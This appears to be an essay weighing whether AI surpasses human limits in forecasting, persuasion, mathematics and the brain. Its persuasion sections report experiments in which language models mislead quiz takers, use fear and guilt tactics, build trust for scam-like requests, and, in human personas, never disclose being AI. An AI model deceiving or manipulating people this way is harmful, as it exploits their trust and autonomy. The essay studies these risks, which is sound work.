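A convincing test would put the strongest AI systems against teams of superforecasters on the same geopolitical questions at the same time. The people could discuss and update their forecasts but not consult the competing systems, and neither side would have access to market prices. If the machines won by a wide margin in several seasons, that would clearly show there is room above human performance. A 20-point lead on the Metaculus scale, as large as the professionals had in mid-2025, would be hard to dismiss. Gaining 0.9 points a month, machines would need almost two years to go from parity to a lead of that size.

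A smaller lead takes more questions to detect. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares the teams on 99 questions from the spring, and its margin of error implies that scores varied by about 18 points from question to question. With that much variation, a comparison would need about 290 questions to have an 80% chance of finding a true 3-point lead statistically significant.

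The questions also have to be ones on which a better forecaster can score noticeably better. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 97% and the best possible forecast is 99%, giving the best forecast instead of the market price improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. People and machines would probably tie on such questions even if one side were much better at hard ones.

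Longer-range forecasts would give a clearer answer. Superforecasters can predict events about five times as far ahead as regular forecasters can, so an AI with the same advantage over superforecasters would predict events 1,500 days ahead as well as they predict events 300 days ahead. Checking this would take years, and nobody has yet rigorously tested AI systems over such periods. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still think top superforecasters are better than AI at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy.

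The institute is also testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can restart the game from the same position many times and count how often each outcome occurs. If one side wins 62 of 100 replays, the best forecast from that position is about 62%, and the irreducible error is about 0.24. The researchers can then measure the forecaster's own error separately, which is impossible for a real election. A game is much simpler than world politics, so the results will not show how accurately real events can be forecast. They could show whether people and machines with the same score are both close to the best possible forecast or both far from it.

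## Persuasion and steered choices: tests on people themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. This prediction is about how exploitable people are, and researchers can test it more directly than their prediction about forecasting, by having a program try to influence people and measuring what they do. In some experiments, the program controls the rewards in a simple game. In others, a language model argues with people in a text conversation.

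### An adversary that practises on a model of people

An adversary like the one that beat KataGo needs far more practice games than any person would sit through. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, avoided this problem by having their adversary practise on a model of human choices, much as the Leela odds bots practised against a network that imitates people. Their method has three stages:

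1. People do an ordinary version of a task, with no adversary. The researchers fit a small neural network, the learner model, to their choices. After each choice and its reward, the network updates a summary of the player's history, made up of at most ten numbers, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.
2. The researchers freeze the learner model and train a second network, the adversary, by trial and error. The adversary decides what the simulated player sees or earns, and it scores when the player does what it is aiming for.
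3. New people do the task against the trained adversary. In two of the three tasks, the learner model follows each person's choices and passes its summary to the adversary, which uses it to decide what to do next.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and earned a cent whenever a smiling face appeared. The adversary tried to make them prefer one side, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. Those 157 people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

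The adversary usually began with a run of rewards on the target. Once a person was choosing the target consistently, it placed the other side's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that side, so most of them went unseen. If the person switched sides, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try on the other side, so the adversary put a reward on the other side on the turn right after such a try.

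The second task tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The adversary could only choose the order of the shapes, without seeing how the person was doing. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip. The 139 people in this test made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

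The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send some of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the trustee could then return any part of it. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, played trustee to 209 people. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, played 155 people and left a smaller gap than the random trustee did, so the same method can also steer people towards a fairer result.

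### Why the laboratory results may not carry over

These adversaries had unusual control because people could learn about the rewards only from the program steering them. People also had no reason to try hard to resist it, since only a few cents were at stake.

Steering people's choices is also different from making them lose. In the first task, someone who always chose the target would collect all 25 of its rewards, and someone who chose at random would expect the same total, 12.5 from each side. The investment game was the only task in which the adversary could keep money that a person had handed over, and even there anyone could guarantee themselves 200 units, or $2, by never sending any.

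The attack also depends on having an accurate model of the target. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm and got it to choose the target 73% of the time. Against the model of human choices, the same adversary succeeded only 58% of the time. Even the adversary trained on the human model did better against that model (76%) than against real people (70%). A manipulator would need records of hundreds of people in nearly the same situation. A betting app might have them, but someone trying to manipulate a head of government would not. People are also less easily misled than machines in at least one respect. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that subtle changes to images affect machines' identifications far more than people's.

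### A quiz with money at stake

Conversation gives an adversary many more ways to influence someone. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people online for a quiz with ten two-option questions. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a partner, either a person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned money when quiz takers followed their advice.

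People who worked alone got 70.2% right. The others' scores depended on their partner:

| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude was better than people at both helping and misleading quiz takers. When it argued for the wrong answer, their scores fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with 8 points when human partners did so.

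Still, the quiz takers had reason to listen to their partners. If a partner is honest half the time, the average score is 70.2% with a human and 68.8% with Claude, so listening lowers scores little or not at all. By the same figures, listening to Claude raises the average score if it is honest more than about 55% of the time. In daily life most people who offer an answer are trying to help, so being persuadable is usually sensible, though a persuader who always lies can exploit that habit.

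The quiz takers also adapted. Claude's advantage over the human partners began at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point with each question. Liu and colleagues looked at people who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, these people followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who had the same experience with a human partner hardly changed their behaviour.

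A follow-up with another language model, DeepSeek v3, found no significant advantage over people overall, though DeepSeek was better at misleading. Results also vary across earlier comparisons of language models with human persuaders, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. The human partners in the quiz had a reason to try hard, but they were ordinary recruits with no training in persuasion. They wrote about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70.

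### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of the causes is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which appeared in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Before and after, they rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation, and estimated how much each feature added to the effect:

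| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

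For the second of these changes, the researchers trained a model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, they used it to choose the reply with the largest predicted shift from at least a dozen candidates. This raised a small open model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, so a persuader doesn't need the largest model. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added very little.

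The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When told to rely on facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made checkable claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift in their opinions remained.

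### Language models against champion debaters

A group with many of the same researchers then looked for stronger human opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people discussed a UK policy for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without knowing which.

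The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They also included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

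| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random recruits | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could read the AI's instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

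Slowing the AI down did remove its lead. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Speed made the difference between a clear lead and a tie in text persuasion, although Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is irrelevant to most real tasks.

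With the same number of words, the best debaters were as persuasive as the machine, so there is little sign here that people choose their arguments badly. But the researchers had only told existing models to write less. A model trained to persuade in 50 words might do better, and nobody has compared a debater's arguments with the best possible 50 words.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

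### True facts or a weakness?

Someone who changes their mind after learning relevant facts has not necessarily been exploited. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers evidence and leaves people free to weigh it, from manipulation, which bypasses or undermines their reasoning. Much of the AI's success looks like rational persuasion. In the experiments with debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

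False claims worked about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied. People evidently could not check claims as fast as they arrived, a weakness that lets a persuader ignore the truth with almost no penalty.

However, lying did not seem to add any advantage. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. The test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

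Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for cruder forms of manipulation. Their experiments involved 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, who had to form a view on public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third of them only read information cards, and the others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the model was told to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the policy conversations, it used them in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for a version that only had a hidden goal, yet the two versions changed opinions about equally. On investments and supplements, the version told to use the tactics did better on some measures. Manipulative tactics therefore sometimes help, but the number of manipulative replies is a poor predictor of how many people a model will persuade.

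### Changing minds and causing action

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether language models could persuade people to sign real petitions, which takes more effort than changing an opinion in a survey. The models talked with people in the UK about eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The two experiments involved 14,779 people, and conversations took about seven minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

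Giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective of eight ways of getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. With so few combinations, they could have missed a moderate correlation, but we can't assume that a model that is good at changing minds is equally good at getting people to act.

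Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Getting sympathisers to sign is nearly the opposite of making people act against their interests.

The experiments with debaters and canvassers also tested persuasion with real money. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when people received a new bonus, neither effect was detectable.

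Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the earlier test with a £20 bonus applies here too, because people often give to charity of their own accord. Canvassers may also do better in person than in a chat window. But unlike the earlier test, this one compared the machine directly with professionals at their own job, and the machine outperformed them by a wide margin.

### Acting against one's own interest

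A persuader can get people to act against their interests either by misleading them about which choice is better for them or by getting them to accept a loss they can see. In the quiz, which tested whether people could be misled, Claude cost them more money than human partners did, though those partners were amateurs and the sums were small. None of these experiments has properly tested whether a persuader can get people to accept a loss they can see.

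Akbulut and colleagues' investment conversations also come close to testing the first. Gemini made people more willing to stake a small bonus on an investment plan than written information did. People believed that the stake might double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, a £1 stake would return about £1.17 on average, so accepting was not clearly a mistake. The study also had no human persuaders for comparison. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so laboratory experiments are unlikely to settle the matter.

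Fraud provides evidence that experiments can't. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting scams, in which criminals win someone's affection through weeks of text messages and then steer them into a fake investment. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations. In one operation they mapped, 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust. Many such workers are trafficking victims who have no previous experience and follow a script.

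A persuader evidently doesn't need to be brilliant to make some people act disastrously against their own interests. Scammers contact huge numbers of people and drop those who seem poor, wary or uninterested. An experiment that reports only the average effect on everyone would not show how exploitable the remaining few are.

Gressel and colleagues also compared a language model with human operators. For a week, 22 people, mostly from a university, exchanged messages with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The participants reported significantly more trust in the program and sent it at least 70% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

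The difference is about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners followed a scammer's playbook but were not real scammers, and participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on the conversations. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The study is better evidence that a program can build trust over a week than that it can defraud people more effectively than a criminal gang.

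The evidence therefore leaves open only a narrow form of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Language models have beaten trained people at changing opinions and raising small donations, and have beaten paid amateurs at making people lose money in a quiz. No study has compared them with skilled salespeople or fraudsters at getting large sums from people. Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much to allow for human persuaders' limited patience, and that allowance could decide the question, since most of the work in a romance scam is patient, friendly messaging. The answer matters to them because, as they say in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, controlling advanced AI would be much easier if concerns about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded.

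### Defences that a chess player lacks

Unlike a chess player, someone in a conversation can walk away without penalty. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. They stayed for seven on average, so they apparently did not feel under attack. Outside a paid survey, few people may want to debate policy with a chatbot for ten minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion. This limit is weaker for a companion program whose messages people look forward to. One participant in the romance study called the program's company "almost addictive".

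Waiting can also help, because the effects of a single conversation fade. But a bank transfer still stands after the opinion that led to it has faded, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. The quiz takers became warier of Claude because they sometimes knew the right answer and could see that it was arguing for the wrong one. A fraudster who spends weeks being pleasant gives the victim few such chances to notice the deception before asking for money.

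Most of these studies prevented people from getting help. Liu and colleagues banned web searches and AI tools, which would have given away many of the answers. Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window, because some of the organisations participants read about were fictitious. These rules make the experiments better controlled, but they probably also make people look more exploitable than they are when they can consult a search engine or a friend. Fraudsters also try to cut people off from help, for example by moving the conversation to a private app.

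A person could also have their own AI check a persuader's claims during the conversation. In the 2025 experiments, researchers measured accuracy with a language model that could search the web, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). A similar system would remove much of the advantage of making claims quickly, but it would help less against a one-sided selection of true facts.

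Automatic checks do badly when there is no false claim to find. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged only a few messages, all of them innocent, such as a joke about someone's awkwardness. Asking the chat partner whether it was an AI did not help either. The researchers gave three leading language models a human persona and asked each of them this question 100 times, in various wordings, and none of the replies disclosed that the model was an AI.

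The filters judged one message at a time, and each message looked friendly. An assistant that knew the whole story, including that a new online friend was now recommending an investment, would be much more likely to recognise the scam, but these studies didn't test one. The victim would also have to consult the assistant, and its maker would have to be trustworthy, because a company that advises millions of people could use the same persuasive ability on them.

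## Mathematics and algorithms: what people had missed

Slowing a language model to human speed removed its lead over champion debaters. Lack of time explains less of what people miss in mathematics, where researchers can spend years on one problem. Yet AI systems found a great deal in 2026 that mathematicians had missed. For a few algorithmic problems, they also proved that no better result is possible, so we can compare decades of expert work with the optimum.

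### The Fourier transform

A digital recording of a sound is a list of numbers, one for each moment. The *discrete Fourier transform* turns it into a list of the same length, with one number for each frequency in the sound. If the n samples are x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the number for frequency k is

X_k = x₀ + x₁w^k + x₂w^(2k) + … + xₙ₋₁w^((n−1)k), where w = e^(−2πi/n).

Working out each frequency separately takes about n steps, or n² steps for all of them. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a much quicker method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which MIT's *Fast Fourier Transform* (2026), a lecture handout, describes as arguably the most important algorithm in modern signal processing. When n is a power of 2, it works as follows:

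1. Separate the samples in even positions from those in odd positions.
2. Find the transform of each half, by splitting it in the same way until only single samples remain.
3. Combine the halves. Each of the n results is a weighted sum of one number from the even half and one from the odd half, so this takes n steps.

The combining takes log₂ n rounds of n steps each, or n log₂ n steps in total. Eight samples take 24 steps instead of 64, and about a million samples (2²⁰) take 21 million instead of 1.1 trillion.

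For decades people found only small savings on this. A 1968 version needed about 4n log₂ n operations on ordinary numbers, which many specialists thought was the minimum. That version held the record for 35 years, until James Van Buskirk reduced the 4 to about 3.78. Nobody knew how much lower the count could go. *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) noted that, without very strong assumptions about the method of calculation, the only known minimum was the trivial one, proportional to n.

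In October 2026 OpenAI found a method for computing the Fourier transform of n samples in about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called it faster only in a very theoretical sense. For a million samples, ignoring constant factors, it would save less than a hundred-thousandth of one step.

OpenAI's next result, on 24 November, was far stronger. It concerns *linear circuits*, in which each gate takes two available numbers, multiplies each by any constant, and adds the results. Each step of the FFT described above is one gate. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI proved that every linear circuit computing the Fourier transform needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates. It also proved that n(log n)^(½+ε) gates are enough, for any positive ε. Both proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every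 step.

For n = 2²⁰, log₂ n is 20, and the square root of 20 is about 4.5. The FFT therefore takes about 20 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 4.5 times as many steps as the optimum, ignoring constants. Cooley and Tukey's method had already cut the number of steps in the direct calculation by a factor of about 52,000, so by this measure people were close to the optimum. The ratio of the FFT's steps to the optimum grows slowly with n, reaching only 10 at 2¹⁰⁰ samples.

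The gap may be even smaller in practice, or zero. OpenAI's proof doesn't give explicit constants for the new method, and the circuit model doesn't count data movement, which takes up much of the time in real programs. Maier expects scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT. Still, thousands of experts had used and studied this algorithm for sixty years without finding the improvement.

Researchers were much further behind in proving what is impossible. Since Leslie Valiant's work in the 1970s, they had tried to show that some explicitly described transform needs more than a fixed multiple of n gates, but had succeeded only under restrictions, such as Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 assumption that no constant in the circuit is larger than 1.

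OpenAI's argument starts from the table of weights that defines the Fourier transform. If a circuit had too few gates, one could write this table as a highly repetitive table plus a small number of corrections, and the proof shows that this is impossible. So people had a nearly optimal algorithm but almost no idea how to prove it was one.

### Wrong guesses about the limit

Experts have also been wrong about the optimum, sometimes in ways that made people look worse than they were. The method taught in school for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same trick can be used repeatedly on larger matrices, on blocks within blocks. With 1,024 rows, this takes 7¹⁰ multiplications (about 282 million) instead of 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

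Strassen's method reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.807. According to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*, another half a century of work brought it down to 2.371. OpenAI reached 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can achieve a lower exponent. People had therefore achieved 84% of the possible reduction from the school method's exponent of 3. For matrices with 1,024 rows, their best exponent implies about 2.3 times the optimal number of steps, again ignoring constants.

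Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2, which would make multiplying matrices almost as fast as writing them down (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in this. They thought the best known exponent was 0.371 too high, but it was only 0.121 too high, so they had overestimated how much they could still improve it by a factor of three.

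People made the opposite mistake about a problem in geometry. The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Rescaling the grid can give n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant and C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and for decades most mathematicians agreed. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with more pairs than it allowed, for infinitely many values of n.

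Excellent specialists worked on these well-defined problems and still misjudged the best possible result. I would therefore give little weight to confident estimates of the best possible result in politics or business, where nobody can prove what it is.

### Counting the open problems

The Fourier transform is only one task. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

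A count like this measures attention to a problem, not its difficulty. Papers may mention a conjecture often because other results depend on it. But ranking by mentions at least makes it harder to choose problems after the fact just because a machine solved them. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, makes a similar point about that hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. People had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in November.

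djbinder found no support for the idea that the machines succeed mostly by finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The idea was a possible explanation because a single number can refute a claim about all numbers, and a fast computer can try a great many, while a proof has to cover every case.

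Counterexamples made up nearly the same share of OpenAI's large release of October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 among the release's 372 results, or 21%. Counterexamples don't always come from brute-force search. The one that disproved Erdős's conjecture had to work for infinitely many values of n, which no computer can check one at a time.

The same release shows that the machines have limits too. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, it fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the 4,000. OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out, so we can't tell whether it does well across mathematics or mainly on certain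 kinds of problems.

### Too little ability, or too few hours?

The Fourier result shows how people compare with a proven optimum, but the count of open problems shows only how they compare with a faster solver. A problem may stay open for decades simply because few people are working on it. If solving it would take one expert about 50 years of full-time work, and experts together spend the equivalent of one full-time year on it annually, it will probably stay open for about 50 years even though they are capable of solving it.

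AI has made that attention very cheap. Leech and colleagues report that each of the October results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Nobody could hire a specialist for several months at that price, let alone for each of 4,000 problems.

Some of the ideas also existed already. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. Sauer had known the trick for years, but no one person can know every field where it might help. This is a human limitation, though better communication between mathematicians could reduce it.

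A lack of effort explains less about the most famous problems. Experts had worked on matrix multiplication for 57 years, and on the Riemann hypothesis for much longer. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes an AI solution to a problem that Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. That effort produced some of the work Yuen is proudest of.

Even on famous problems, people may have put their effort in the wrong place. Someone who believes that the matrix exponent is 2 has little reason to look for a proof that it is larger. Aaronson doubted this common belief, but still thought that disproving it would be nearly as hard as settling P versus NP, the central open question of computer science. A researcher with one career would sensibly avoid such a problem. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* quotes Ryan Williams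 of MIT calling another circuit problem "almost a black hole for research from the early 1970s". A company that can buy an attempt for a few hundred dollars risks much less.

The history of the Riemann hypothesis gives some support to both explanations. A week before the proof, forecasters expected one around 2035. But according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared with other mathematicians a draft proof of about 900 pages, written without AI. Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If Masullo can repair it, one person was perhaps a few years behind the machine. If not, the proof may have been further out of human reach than the draft suggests.

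Alpöge's proof was also joint work between him and Claude. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and found the right situation in which to apply them. Claude then took over much of the work and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced" him near the end.

I think the results are strong evidence that people were slow and missed connections between fields, but much weaker evidence that people could never have found these proofs.

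### An old human method for elliptic curves

People's methods have mattered even more in the search for unusual *elliptic curves*, which have equations such as y² = x³ + 17. Mathematicians look for points on these curves whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions, such as (−2, 3) and (2, 5) on this one. A straight line through those two points meets the curve again at a third, (¼, 33/8). Repeating this with lines, tangents and reflections produces every such point from the original two.

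The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed, not counting those that generate only finitely many points. This curve has rank 2. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record to at least 32 since August, using a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006.

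People had raised the record rank by one in 18 years, and the new searches raised it by three in a few months. But the technique was twenty years old, so part of the earlier delay was probably due to a shortage of labour and computing rather than of ideas. Nobody has proved whether ranks have a maximum, so 32 could be close to the highest possible rank, or there could be curves of every rank.

### Answers that a computer can check

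A computer can check a proof written in Lean much as an engine can score a chess move, but more reliably, because the engine's score is only an estimate. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long. The day after its release, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had verified every step.

Reliable checking lets a solver succeed even when most of its attempts fail. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of being right. With a perfect checker, a solver that makes 300 attempts and discards the wrong ones has a 95% chance of finding at least one correct solution. Without a checker, the solver has to choose one answer and will probably be wrong. A strategy for a company or a peace negotiation is harder to check, and a failed attempt can do lasting damage.

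Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Understanding AI likewise suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. These views are closer than they look, and differ mainly over how many important tasks have checkable answers, or will have them once a more capable AI has helped to design the tests.

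Mathematics is partly open-ended too, because somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking and which results are important. OpenAI's November paper on matrices contained, as an intermediate step, a result about how many logic gates a computer needs to tell whether a list contains duplicates, the problem that Williams compared to a black hole. OpenAI did not present this result as a discovery. Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the paper, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had recognised its importance.

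Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already raised a related worry in an open letter in September 2026. They warned that using open problems to test AI models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter, according to Hindustan Times.

AI could do less well on open-ended tasks even if people are far from the optimum there, because such tasks are harder to train a machine on and better answers are harder to recognise. Until November, nobody could say how far even the FFT was from the best possible circuit, although that problem has an exact definition.

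### When an opponent finds the algorithm first

Mathematics has no opponent to exploit what people miss, so when they miss a theorem, they usually lose only what they could have done with it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas.

Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages with codes that depend on certain calculations taking far too long to carry out. For the codes in common use, the evidence that these calculations are slow is largely that nobody has published a fast method. Decades of failed attempts can prove little, as the history of matrix multiplication and the FFT shows. Someone who secretly found a fast method could read messages or forge signatures while everyone else still thought the codes were safe.

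Aaronson expects that some of the algorithms AI finds will break codes now in use. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their recent findings in cryptography, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. People who learn of a weakness in time can move to a different code, but replacing one across banks, phones and government systems takes years. An attacker could also store encrypted messages now and read them after finding a way to break the code, and changing the code later would not protect those messages.

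## The human brain: whether it is near a physical or biological limit

The strongest case that human intelligence is near its maximum would be to show that brains have a limit, like the one OpenAI proved for Fourier transform circuits, and that people are close to it. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, argues that learning has an optimum and that clever people are not far below it. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues that the brain uses nearly as little energy as computing hardware of its kind can.

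### Intelligence as a ratio

In a series of posts in March 2026, Chollet described intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He thinks people wrongly picture it as something like height, which could increase without end. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, more work hardly changes it. He concedes that smart people are not quite at the bound, and that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but he says people can mostly get these advantages from external tools. The economist Noah Smith quotes the posts in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*

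The ratio comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his tests, quotes the paper's definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differ from those it has practised. Skill alone doesn't measure intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" it.

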